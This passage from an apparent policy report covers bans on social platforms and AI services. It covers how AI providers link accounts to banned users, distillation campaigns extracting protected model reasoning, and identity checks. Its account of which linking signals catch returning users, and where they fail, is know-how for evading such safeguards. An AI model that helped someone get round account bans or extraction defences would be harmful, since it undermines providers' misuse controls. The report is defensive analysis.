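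Many users had joined Gab before they were banned from Twitter. Among 1,961 of the Twitter users, 41% already had a Gab account when they were last active on Twitter, and the other 59% opened one afterward.

Ali and colleagues started from Gab, so they can't tell what share of suspended people moved there. They also missed anyone who changed names or gave up, and they had no comparison group of people Twitter hadn't banned. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) has such a group. It studies verified users of Gettr, a Twitter clone popular with the American far right, and compares 454 whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who said they still used Twitter. The banned users were five times as active on Gettr and more likely to stay there. But those still on Twitter could divide their time between the two sites, so the gap doesn't show that a ban makes people post more in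 total. Users active on both sites were more toxic on Twitter, where they could start arguments with political opponents.

Followers can move to other sites too. Several large platforms banned thousands of accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* (Buntain, Innes and colleagues, 2023) found that many users told their audiences they were leaving for alternative sites. Such announcements don't seem to make up for the attention lost to a ban, at least for well-known people. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) reports that bans reduced the attention influencers received online overall, not just on the site that banned them.

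### Islamic State supporters who kept returning

The best-studied case of banned users repeatedly returning to the same service is that of Islamic State supporters on Twitter. According to *Finding Online Extremists in Social Networks* (Klausen, Marks and Zaman, 2016), Twitter said in August 2016 that it had closed over 360,000 such accounts, and suspended users quickly opened new ones. Nobody knows how many people held those accounts. One supporter told Amarasingam (*What Twitter Really Means for Islamic State Supporters*, 2015) that he had lost more than 90 accounts and did not plan to slow down. If everyone had lost that many, the 360,000 accounts would have belonged to about 4,000 people.

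Berger and Perez (2016), in *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter*, monitored a list of mostly English-speaking Islamic State supporters from June to October 2015. The list usually held more than 1,000 accounts, including some that did not support the group. In the last four weeks of daily monitoring, Twitter suspended about 1.8% of the listed accounts a day. If every account was equally at risk, 42% would have been suspended within 30 days. New and returning accounts replaced suspended ones, so the network neither grew nor collapsed. Its members' average follower count ranged from 327 to 480 and levelled off at about 350.

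Berger and Perez also followed the four people who had returned most often. All four lost followers over the period and rarely regained their earlier numbers, even when Twitter left a new account alone for several days. This is good evidence that repeated suspension can reduce a person's reach, but four people are a small sample, and several days is a short time to rebuild a following. The study had no comparison group, so some of the decline may have come from falling interest in the Islamic State.

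In *Resurgent Insurgents*, Wright, Denney and colleagues (2016) developed ways to identify returning jihadists in larger numbers and concluded that suspension disrupted them less than earlier researchers had thought. Berger and Perez's findings may also be right, because they looked at the people Twitter suspended most often. Someone who loses one account and then goes a few months without another suspension could recover much better. Wright and colleagues also warn that researchers who fail to recognise returners distort their own data. For example, if they count one person's six short-lived accounts as six people, the movement looks larger and each member's following looks smaller than it really is.

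*Disrupting Daesh* (2017), by Conway, Khawaja, Lakhani and colleagues, compared 722 accounts that supported the Islamic State with 451 that supported other jihadist groups, which Twitter pursued much less. Twitter suspended more than 25% of the pro-Islamic State accounts within five days of their creation and less than 1% of the others, according to the University of Sussex's *Wider action needed on extreme Twitter accounts*. The accounts supporting other groups gained 13 times as many followers, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter 'becoming less effective' as platform for Islamic State*. The two sets of accounts differed in other ways, so suspension may not explain the whole gap, but accounts suspended within days have little time to gain followers.

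Many Islamic State supporters moved to the messaging service Telegram, where they were harder to remove but also harder to find. Berger and Perez quote a post urging supporters to return to Twitter because hardly anyone from the general public would follow a Telegram channel. A message board that supporters announced in December 2015 already had 95 members and gained only seven more in the next three weeks. Lakhani and Conway point out in *Islamic State's Twitter network is decimated* that fewer people see the propaganda on Telegram, but those who do may be more committed and therefore more dangerous. The move is bad for propagandists, but it may not help the police, who worry about the few people who might carry out an attack.

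### When Reddit closed forums but left accounts open

In the summer of 2015, Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and a forum for racist abuse of Black Americans. In June 2020, it closed about 2,000 more forums under a new rule against hateful content. Because the members kept their accounts, researchers could see what they did next.

Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) studied the 2015 closures in *You Can't Stay Here*. They matched each member of the closed forums with a similar user of a related forum that stayed open, based on account age, number of posts and score from other users' votes. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, and Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, studied the June 2020 closures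 using difference-in-differences. This method subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among members of the closed forums, so that site-wide trends cancel out.

| | 2015, Chandrasekharan and colleagues | June 2020, Cima and colleagues | June 2020, Di Lizia and Shevchenko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members followed | 22,211 from r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 from the racist forum | 16,540 regulars of 15 forums | 189,950 people who had commented in any of 112 forums |
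| Comparison group | Matched users of related forums | About 17,000 users of three popular forums | All other users, with an extra check against similar forums that stayed open |
| Stopped using Reddit | 21% against 10%, and 19% against 16% | 16% against 2% | No visible difference |
| Activity of those who stayed | No change attributable to the closures | Fell | Rose 5% to 10% among the most active |
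| Hateful language of those who stayed | At least 80% fewer hate words | 4% less toxic | About 20% fewer slurs |

All three studies found less hateful language afterwards, but the sizes of the drops are not comparable. Di Lizia and Shevchenko point out that the 2015 study counted what members had written in the closed forums. Nobody could post there afterwards, so part of the 80% drop was automatic. The later studies counted only comments elsewhere on Reddit and found much smaller changes. Even the 20% figure seems too high, because it compares a fall of 0.38 slurs per 1,000 comments with an average of 1.86 for everyone in the data. Members of the closed forums averaged 3.81, and relative to that average the fall is about 10%.

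The 2015 study showed more convincingly that neither the newcomers nor the existing users of the forums to which members moved used significantly more hate words afterwards. Members tried to start replacements, such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit closed them or they died out within weeks. Di Lizia and Shevchenko likewise found no sign that the communities re-formed on Reddit after 2020. Members briefly replied to one another more often, probably to discuss the closures, and then stopped.

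The two studies of the 2020 closures differ most on whether people left, and much of this may be due to their comparison groups. Before the closures, users in Cima and colleagues' comparison group wrote about 1,090 comments each elsewhere on Reddit, while the forum members wrote about 500. Heavy users seldom quit, so comparing the members with them probably exaggerates how many the closures drove away. Di Lizia and Shevchenko compared members with everyone, including casual users who often leave anyway, which would hide some departures. They also measured departures weekly, and the rate for the most affected members was within half a percentage point of the rate for other users, a difference that could still add up over six months.

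The disagreement about activity may also be smaller than it appears. In Cima and colleagues' data, comments per active user fell by about 20% among forum members and by 26% in the comparison group. Relative to other users, those who stayed may therefore have become slightly more active, as Di Lizia and Shevchenko found. This calculation is rough because the earlier averages include people who later left. Di Lizia and Shevchenko give the increase as 10% in their introduction but about 5% in their results. The increase came from members of left-wing forums, who commented about 15% more, while the most active right-wing members showed no change. This may be because left-wing users could find substitutes on Reddit more easily.

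The averages also don't show that a small group became more toxic. Cima and colleagues found that the toxicity scores of 5% of members rose by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score had been about 0.14. Most of these members did not post much more than before, which limited the damage.

None of the three studies followed people after they left Reddit, and some of those people regrouped elsewhere. At least 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate also appeared on Voat, a similar site with fewer rules. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) compares that group with r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory that Reddit also closed. People generally posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, but the most active 1% of the QAnon members who left Reddit posted more. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) describes two independent forums that formed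 after Reddit closed r/incels in 2017 and grew rapidly. It also cites research on Trump supporters who moved from Reddit to their own website, where they posted less but became more toxic and radical. Closing a forum can therefore improve Reddit while leaving a smaller, more extreme group on a site that Reddit can't moderate.

### Losing an audience, and having none to lose

The Twitter studies suggest that suspending someone can reduce harm even when the person always comes back, because followers arrive slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a propagandist gains 20 followers a day. After 100 days without a suspension he has 2,000, and his average audience over the period is 1,000. If Twitter suspends him every ten days, he never has more than 200, and his average audience is 100. He can post just as much as before and reach a tenth as many people. In general:

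average audience = followers gained per day × days between suspensions ÷ 2

Real users who return do somewhat better than this, because some of their old followers look for them. But those followers have to recognise them. Klausen and colleagues observed that returning Islamic State supporters often reused similar names and profile pictures and followed some of the same people again, and that some accounts existed just to announce who was back. Twitter and its users could see the same signs, so a propagandist who makes himself easier for followers to find also makes himself easier for the company to catch.

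Someone who uses a chatbot alone has no followers who need to find his new account, so he has no reason to reuse a name or picture. The chatbot can answer his questions as well on a new account as on the old one. If the provider closed his account every ten days, he would lose only the time it takes to sign up again, and his use of the model would hardly fall. Other people are also less likely to report him, because his private conversations have no other readers. Twitter relied mainly on reports from users to find extremists, and its automated tools identified only a little over a third of the accounts it suspended for promoting terrorism.

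A person banned by an AI provider loses his saved conversations, his settings and whatever remains of a paid subscription. These losses matter to someone who has spent months on a project or has grown attached to a chatbot that remembers him, but they are unlikely to stop a person planning violence, who can pay again or use a free account. The share of harm that an AI provider's ban removes therefore depends much more on keeping the person out than it does on Twitter, where a banned user who returns still loses readers.

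Some people whom AI providers ban have an audience, but usually on another service. A propagandist who writes posts with a chatbot and publishes them on Telegram keeps his followers when the AI provider closes his account. He can continue producing posts by opening a new account, using another company's model or writing them himself.

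## How AI providers link new accounts to banned ones

AI providers rarely have a face or a confirmed name by which to recognise a banned user who opens a new account. They rely instead on account linking, which means inferring from payments, devices, networks and behaviour that two accounts belong to the same person or group. Most of what providers have published about account linking concerns organised groups with thousands of accounts.

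### What providers compare

One of the more detailed descriptions is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude in violation of its terms. It connected their accounts through network addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, repetitive prompts and request metadata (technical information that accompanies each message). Each of these signals has innocent explanations:

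| Signal | What a match suggests | When innocent people match |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | One person pays for both accounts | A parent or employer pays for several people, or a thief used someone's card |
| Device | Someone used both accounts on one phone or computer | Families and libraries share computers, and people sell old phones |
| Network address | Both users connected from one place or through one service | Students on a campus, colleagues in an office, customers of one mobile operator |
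| Request metadata | The same software or organisation sent the messages | Colleagues, or strangers who use the same program |
| Timing | One operator or program controls both accounts | A class that starts an exercise together |
| Content | Both accounts are working on the same task | People who copied a popular prompt from a website |

If a new account uses the same payment card as a banned one, that is fairly strong evidence that the same person is behind both, because replacing a card usually involves a bank. Prepaid cards are easier to replace, but OpenAI's *Why was my credit card declined?* says customers can't use them to buy API credits, which developers use to run OpenAI's models from their own software. A matching card shows only who paid, though, and that person may not be the one using the account. OpenAI's *Billing questions* lists an article for customers whose app-store subscription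 belongs to a different ChatGPT account, which could easily happen in a family that shares one app-store login.

A service can recognise a device by combining details such as its browser version, screen size and language settings into a "fingerprint". *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026), a blog post by the German IT company ctsd, says OpenAI uses this technique to limit accounts. Different devices can sometimes have the same fingerprint. If one device in 100,000 had the same fingerprint as a banned user's laptop, about 100 of the next 10 million accounts would match it by chance. Identical computers in a school would match one another far more often.

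Network addresses are weaker evidence, especially when people use a VPN, a service that hides their address by sending their traffic through another computer. Thousands of unrelated customers can then appear to connect from the same place. Operators of influence campaigns use VPNs, but so do travellers and people whose employers require it. A reply signed by OpenAI Support and reposted on longform.social advised a customer with restricted access to use one trusted device on one trusted network, with any VPN turned off. Many people who use a laptop at work and a phone while commuting could not follow that advice for long.

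Metadata can identify the people behind an account. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the matches.

Providers can also compare what people write, as the Wikipedia and Reddit studies did. Repetition across accounts is more useful than personal style for finding organised groups. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

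### Networks of thousands of accounts

Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges in the three campaigns, an average of about 670 exchanges per account. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies bought access from resellers who ran large numbers of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the extraction requests with requests from unrelated customers.

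Reselling makes bans harder to enforce because the provider sees only the reseller's account, and a banned person could be one of many customers using it. Closing the account would also cut off harmless customers, some of whom may not know the reseller is breaking the rules.

OpenAI faced a campaign that spread its activity much more thinly across accounts. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (OpenAI, 30 September 2026) describes an attempt to extract the protected reasoning of the company's models, the internal record of how a model works through a task. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each. By 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users. A limit on messages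 per account would have missed them, because they stood out only as a group, with thousands of accounts making the same unusual kind of request.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no evidence for this and was unsure whether all the activity was connected. If the attribution is right, Moonshot was still extracting outputs from American models five months after Anthropic publicly accused it. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of sending millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. A group that already uses several providers can keep using the others while it replaces the accounts that one of them closed.

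The evidence that banned users return to the same provider is mostly descriptive. Anthropic writes that when it bans one of a reseller's accounts, "a new one takes its place". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports "recidivism" by an influence operation that probably came from Russia. These reports show that organised groups come back, but not how many do or how often the provider recognises them.

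Some operations continue without the provider's model. In a case study of a network that resembled earlier Chinese influence operations, OpenAI says some of the network's X accounts remained active after the company banned the operators from ChatGPT. The operators may have written the later posts themselves or used another model.

A ban may also affect only a small part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as an expert community based in Israel. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, the operators used ChatGPT for social media posts and replies but not for the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 of those articles and found that 34 were copied from real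 academics' work. The ban took ChatGPT away from the operators, but they could still copy articles. Their campaign was reaching almost nobody at the time.

### Why losing an account is a running cost

How much a ban costs an organised group depends on how long the account lasted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reseller spends $25 on opening an account and earns $5 a day from it. The account pays for itself after five days. In general:

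profit per account = daily earnings × average days before closure − cost of opening the account

If the provider closes 5% of the reseller's accounts each day, an account lasts about 20 days on average and makes a profit of $75. At 10% a day, the profit is still $25. The reseller stops making money only when the provider closes 20% a day, so a provider can close thousands of accounts a week without putting resellers out of business.

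Closing a reseller's whole network at once hurts the reseller more than closing accounts one at a time, because it also loses accounts that are a day old and have earned almost nothing. OpenAI has closed thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of connected accounts this way in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of a report on distillation that OpenAI published on 20 November. But one mistaken link can attach an innocent household or office to the network, and everyone there then loses access at the same time.

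The provider can also make accounts more expensive to open, but phone checks alone would not do much. At the average American price in the Cambridge index, passing phone checks for the 15,000 users in the July campaign would have cost $3,900. Stricter sign-up rules also inconvenience legitimate users. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use, and that their efforts against misuse have had mixed success.

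OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian fraud network that posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia. The network used an automated chatbot as well as ChatGPT.

Influence operations don't need to make a profit. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that tried to influence American debates about AI and technology policy. One group also used ChatGPT to edit work reports, according to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026). People who write work reports presumably have managers, so they will need another account right away if they lose one. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which a user connected with Chinese law enforcement edited status reports that OpenAI took as signs of a "large-scale,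 resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

Most of these detection methods would not help catch someone who returns alone to plan an attack, because one account can't produce synchronised traffic or send the same prompt hundreds of times. The provider has to recognise the person's card, device or network, or the content of their conversations. OpenAI's failure to detect the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account shows that a provider can miss all of these signs.

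Providers can also defend against extraction by building models that resist it. This resistance applies to every account, including those the provider has failed to link to banned ones. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

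### OpenAI's measures of November 2026

OpenAI's limit on paid accounts, introduced around 2 November, covers Go, Plus and Pro subscriptions. 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reports that the company published a help article explaining the card and device limits. Customers who reach the limit see the message "Device limit reached", according to 机器之心. ctsd reports that signing out of an account does not free up a slot and that OpenAI has not published the maximum.

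ctsd describes the purpose as stopping people from combining several cheap subscriptions to avoid paying for a more expensive plan. The limit makes large networks more expensive too, but it should have little effect on a dangerous person who needs only one account. It apparently counts active subscriptions, so an account that OpenAI has closed might not count at all. The records behind the limit could be more useful than the limit itself, because a provider that knows which devices its paid accounts use can check whether a new subscriber's device once belonged to a banned one. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it does this.

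In unconfirmed reports that began on 7 November, users said OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. The reports involved free API accounts, shared team accounts and $200-a-month Pro subscriptions, and most users said they had received no email (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026)). Some lost access to years of conversations. 第一财经 says that OpenAI's systems closed the accounts in batches without individual human review, but it seems to base this on users' reports.

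According to 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), one Pro subscriber wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had closed his account because it suspected a link to an account it had closed earlier. He denied ever having owned or used another account, but OpenAI refused his appeal about an hour after he made it. He may have been lying, or OpenAI may have wrongly linked him to a banned user, perhaps because they shared a card, device or network. An hour is long enough for a person to check clear evidence or for software to send a standard reply.

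OpenAI's only known response came from its support account on the company's developer forum, where another Pro subscriber had complained. Support said it couldn't discuss individual accounts in public and directed people to the link in the ban email or to an appeal form, but did not explain the closure. 凤凰网科技 points out that the cases may not belong to a single wave of bans. OpenAI says it was already closing thousands of accounts in some weeks, so the number of complaints alone doesn't show that it had changed its approach. For example, if 1% of 20,000 closures in a week were mistakes, 200 people would have reason to complain.

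OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists four changes that took effect on 20 November, none of which deals specifically with people who return after a ban. The changes are clearer restrictions on using OpenAI's models to train competing ones; clearer protections for children and requirements for high-stakes uses; approval rules for national security and law enforcement work; and an approval requirement for services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models.

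The approval requirement could still help enforce bans. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) exempt apps that use an OpenAI model for some of their features, so the rule is aimed at services that pass on access to the model itself. OpenAI could refuse to approve a reseller that doesn't keep out banned users, although the policies don't list this condition. Resellers that use thousands of fraudulent accounts to hide what they do are unlikely to apply for approval.

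### When most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate detector for dangerous users who return would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose people open 10 million new accounts, 1,000 of which belong to people the provider has banned as dangerous. A detector that catches 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 900 accounts correctly and 9,999 wrongly, so only about 8% of its flags would be right.

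The share of flags that are correct depends on how rare the returning users are. If 100,000 of the 10 million accounts belonged to fraud networks, the same detector would flag 90,000 correctly and 9,900 wrongly, so 90% of its flags would be right. A system can therefore work well against bulk fraud but be wrong too often about dangerous individuals to ban them automatically.

A second signal can help a great deal. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds:

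odds after a flag = odds before × (share of returners flagged ÷ share of other users flagged)

The odds that a new account belongs to a dangerous user returning after a ban start at 1 to 9,999. The detector flags 90% of these users and 0.1% of others, so a flag multiplies the odds by 900, to about 1 to 11. Suppose a second, independent signal matches 90% of returning dangerous users and 1% of others. If the flagged account also matches this signal, the odds rise by another factor of 90, to about 8 to 1.

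This works only if the two signals tend to be wrong about different people. Members of a family may share a card, a tablet and a home network, so someone who matches a banned relative on one signal will probably match on the others. The table shows how much this matters if the second signal and the human reviewers each confirm 90% of the returners the detector flagged.

| Method | Returners flagged | Innocent users flagged | Flags that are right |
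|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| With an independent second signal | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| With a second signal that half of the wrongly flagged users also match | 810 | 5,000 | 14% |
| Detector and human reviewers who clear 95% of innocent users | 810 | 500 | 62% |

Adding any of the extra checks also raises the number of returning banned users the provider misses, from 100 of the 1,000 with the detector alone to 190.

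The assumption that reviewers clear 95% of innocent users is optimistic unless the reviewers have information that the detector lacked. A reviewer who sees only that two accounts used the same tablet can't tell whether the new account belongs to the banned man or to his sister. The conversations might show which of them is using it, but a new account has few conversations, and reading them intrudes on the privacy of the roughly 10,000 innocent people flagged. At ten minutes per case, reviewing all 10,899 flags would take about 1,800 hours.

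To find the 900 people whom the provider considers dangerous, reviewers would have to look at only about 12 accounts for each one they found, which may be reasonable. Banning all 12 would be much harder to justify. A match with a banned account is a good reason to review the new account, but rarely enough on its own to close it.

### Mistakes and appeals

机器之心 reports that OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after he had been reverse engineering software (taking it apart to learn how it works). After 11 days, the company restored his account, apologised and told him that it had never prohibited reverse engineering. The mistake was about his conduct rather than his identity, so better account linking would not have prevented it.

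Mistakes can affect whole organisations. 第一财经 reports that in 2026 Anthropic closed more than 60 legitimate paid accounts at once and, in a separate case, cut off a company with three million users. It says the customers in both cases could appeal only through a form and received no specific explanation. Nobody has published a reliable overall error rate, but a rate of just 1% would mean that 114,000 of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 were mistakes. Many of the 11.4 million banned accounts were probably bulk registrations whose bans nobody would bother to appeal.

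OpenAI tells users in its policies that they can appeal if they think it has made a mistake, and that it "will work to make things right". But an appeal is of little use to someone who doesn't know what evidence to respond to. The subscriber accused of a link to a closed account could only deny it, and it is almost impossible to prove that you have never had another account. If OpenAI had told him that a device linked the two accounts, he could have explained that he bought his phone second-hand and sent the receipt as proof.

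A useful ban notice would name the rule the provider thinks the user broke. If the provider closed the account because of a link to a banned one, the notice would also state the kind of link and roughly when the earlier ban took place. It would explain how to appeal, how long a decision should take, and what will happen to the user's files and subscription in the meantime. The provider should send the notice to an address that still works after the account is closed, and show it at login for anyone who misses the email.

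Providers have good reasons not to disclose all their evidence for a link. A person who learns exactly which detail linked him to a banned account can change it next time. Naming the earlier account could also reveal to a woman that her husband had been banned for violent conversations. The kind of link and an approximate date usually give an innocent person enough to respond to, and reveal much less. In the most serious cases the provider might have to withhold even those, which makes it more important that someone who wasn't involved in the original decision sees the full evidence.

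Whoever reviews an appeal needs the authority to reverse the ban and should respond to the user's explanation instead of repeating the original finding. If the appeal succeeds, the provider should restore the user's conversations and refund them for the time they lost. It should also delete the mistaken link between accounts, which may otherwise lead its software to ban the same person again. Even when a ban stands, the provider could safely give most users a copy of their own notes and work, leaving out any material that would help them hurt someone.

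Providers could also publish the number of appeals and reversals for each type of ban. Many wrongly banned people never appeal, so the reversal rate would differ from the error rate. If a provider wrongly banned 10,000 people, a fifth of them appealed and half of those appeals succeeded, it would record 1,000 reversals and miss the other 9,000 mistakes. It could estimate the missed mistakes by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of unappealed bans.

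## Identity checks for access to AI models

With account linking, a provider can only guess who is behind a new account. An identity document could often confirm who it is, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both began requesting one from more users. These checks raise identity assurance, the confidence a service can have that an account belongs to a particular real person. But they help enforce a ban only if the provider also knows the identity of the person it banned.

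### Claiming, validating and verifying an identity

The main American standard is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology sets rules for services that check people's identities. It divides a check into three steps:

1. **Resolution:** the applicant claims an identity by giving details and documents, and the service works out which single person they refer to.
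2. **Validation:** the service confirms that the documents are genuine and the details correct, for example by consulting the issuer's records.
3. **Verification:** the service confirms that the applicant owns the documents, for example by comparing a live selfie with the photograph on a passport.

An invented name should fail validation. A stolen passport may pass validation because it is genuine, but the thief should fail verification. NIST defines three identity assurance levels (IALs), each stricter than the last:

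| Level | Evidence | Proof of ownership | What it would add to a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity check | None | None | Nothing, because the ban applies only to the account |
| IAL1 | One piece, such as a driving licence | Basic, such as returning a code sent to the applicant's phone | Makes it hard to open accounts in bulk under invented names |
| IAL2 | Two pieces, or one whose digital signature the service can check | Stricter, such as a face comparison or a code posted to the applicant's address | Makes it harder to return with a forged or stolen document |
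| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | A trained agent supervises the applicant on site, and the service stores a face image or fingerprint | Makes it very hard to return under another name |

Even IAL3, the strictest level of identity check, does not enforce a ban unless the provider compares each new applicant with the people it has banned. If the provider never verified a banned user's identity, it may have no name to compare, and that user can pass the check with their own passport. New checks will therefore do little to keep out people who were banned before the checks were introduced. They might still discourage someone who is planning a crime and doesn't want to give a real name, and the provider would have a name to give the police if it later made a referral.

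A provider that compares only document numbers will miss someone who switches from a passport to a driving licence, because the two have different numbers. Names and birth dates can belong to more than one person, as the British gambling register shows. Comparing faces avoids both problems but causes false matches of its own. NIST lets a service search a database for an applicant's face if the search wrongly matches no more than one person in 1,000. At that limit, searching for 10 million new users would wrongly match about 10,000 of them. NIST requires a person to review each match before the service rejects the applicant, because the two accounts may belong to twins.

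### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI started with developers, introducing a check in April 2025 for organisations that wanted to use its advanced models through the API, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports. Its current rules, set out in *API Organization Verification*, are broader. OpenAI may require a check of the business, the individual or both before it grants access to certain products, features or models, some of which also need a separate review and approval.

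OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (June 2026), an explainer from the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网, gave the limit as one organisation per document every 90 days, so OpenAI may have tightened it since. To enforce the limit, OpenAI has to keep some record of who has already verified, and that record could also stop a banned person from verifying again. But people who fail the check keep whatever access they already had, so the check protects the advanced features and does not keep a banned person off ordinary ChatGPT.

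ChatGPT has a different check, for age. Since January 2026, software has estimated whether each user is a minor from the account's age and active hours, how the person uses it and the age they gave, according to *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. An adult whom the software mistakes for a minor can lift the restrictions with a selfie, an identity document or both. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI learns only that the person is an adult. That is good for privacy but makes the check useless for enforcing bans, since most banned users are presumably adults too.

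Under rules that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic may ask users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to confirm their age or identity, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The change does not apply to its Team and Enterprise plans or its developer platform, so a banned person whose employer provides Claude might never be asked.

Anthropic could check the identity of far more users than its spokesperson described. The spokesperson said the check was for a small subset of accounts that the company had flagged but not banned, and that it gave their owners a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). But Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists access to certain capabilities, routine "platform integrity checks" and other safety measures as possible reasons for a check.

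| | OpenAI's organisation check | Anthropic's identity check |
|---|---|---|
| What the person shows | A physical government ID, and a selfie if asked | A physical government ID, and sometimes a live selfie |
| Who holds the images | Not stated in the help article | Persona, an outside company; Anthropic can view them, for example during an appeal |
| How long they are kept | No published period | Anthropic decides, but gives no period |
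| What happens after a failure | No manual override; some users can retry or appeal | Several attempts, then a request for help |

According to CyberInsider, Anthropic may also collect ID numbers and facial geometry templates. The templates, like those used in casinos, could help Anthropic recognise a banned user who returns with a different document, but the company has not said whether it compares new users with banned ones.

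Both checks are weaker than they may look. A driving licence alone does not meet NIST's evidence requirement for IAL2, and a passport meets it only if the service verifies the digital signature in the chip. Both companies ask for a picture of a physical document and refuse digital licences. NIST, however, accepts digital evidence, and a digital signature is much harder to forge than a picture.

The American government has also given providers a reason to check identities that is unrelated to bans. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone. According to Techzine, it did so because it had no immediate way to verify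 users' identities. Better identity checks might have kept the models available to Americans, but only if they relied on documents that show nationality, which driving licences usually do not.

### Checking everyone, some capabilities or suspected accounts

A provider could check every user, only those who want dangerous capabilities, or only those whom it suspects of returning after a ban. The cost depends partly on how often honest people fail. NIST allows document-checking software to reject up to 10% of genuine documents, and face-matching software to reject up to 1% of people who are who they claim to be. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that an honest person fails the first attempt is at most:

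1 − (0.90 × 0.99) = 10.9%

These are the worst rates NIST permits, not measurements of any AI provider's system. Many people who fail the first time would pass with a better photograph. The table applies these rates to the earlier example, in which 10 million people open accounts and 1,000 of them are dangerous users returning after a ban. It assumes that 1% of new users want the dangerous capabilities.

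| Who is checked | People checked | Honest people who fail at first | Dangerous returners checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 million | Up to 1.09 million | All 1,000 |
| Users who want dangerous capabilities | 100,000 | Up to about 10,900 | Only those who want the capabilities |
| Accounts the detector flags | 10,899 | Up to about 1,090 | 900 |

Checking everyone would be the most effective option, as it is in Swiss casinos. It is also the only one of the three that would probably have stopped the Tumbler Ridge attacker from using a second account in her own name. OpenAI's detection system missed that account, so a check limited to suspected accounts would not have reached her, and there is no public sign that she wanted a capability that would have required special approval. But the provider would have to ask 9,999,000 other people for their documents to catch 1,000.

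Checking identity only for access to dangerous capabilities spares most users and focuses on the people who could do the most damage with an advanced model. Someone who wants help with a biology experiment that could be misused usually has an employer and a professional reason, and can reasonably expect some questions. A provider could even ask for an in-person check at IAL3, which would be excessive for ordinary uses such as finding a recipe. But users can do plenty of harm without these capabilities. A fraudster can write convincing messages with an ordinary model, and someone planning a shooting may only want to discuss it with a chatbot.

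Checking suspected accounts is the cheapest option and is kinder than banning them all. In the example, 9,999 innocent people would be asked for identification instead of losing their accounts, and the brother of a banned man could show that he is someone else. However, the provider can clear him with confidence only if it knows the banned man's name. Otherwise it learns that the new user is a real person called Daniel, but not whether it banned Daniel before. A provider could reduce this problem by asking for identification before it bans a verified threat, but many users would abandon the account rather than comply.

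#### People without acceptable documents

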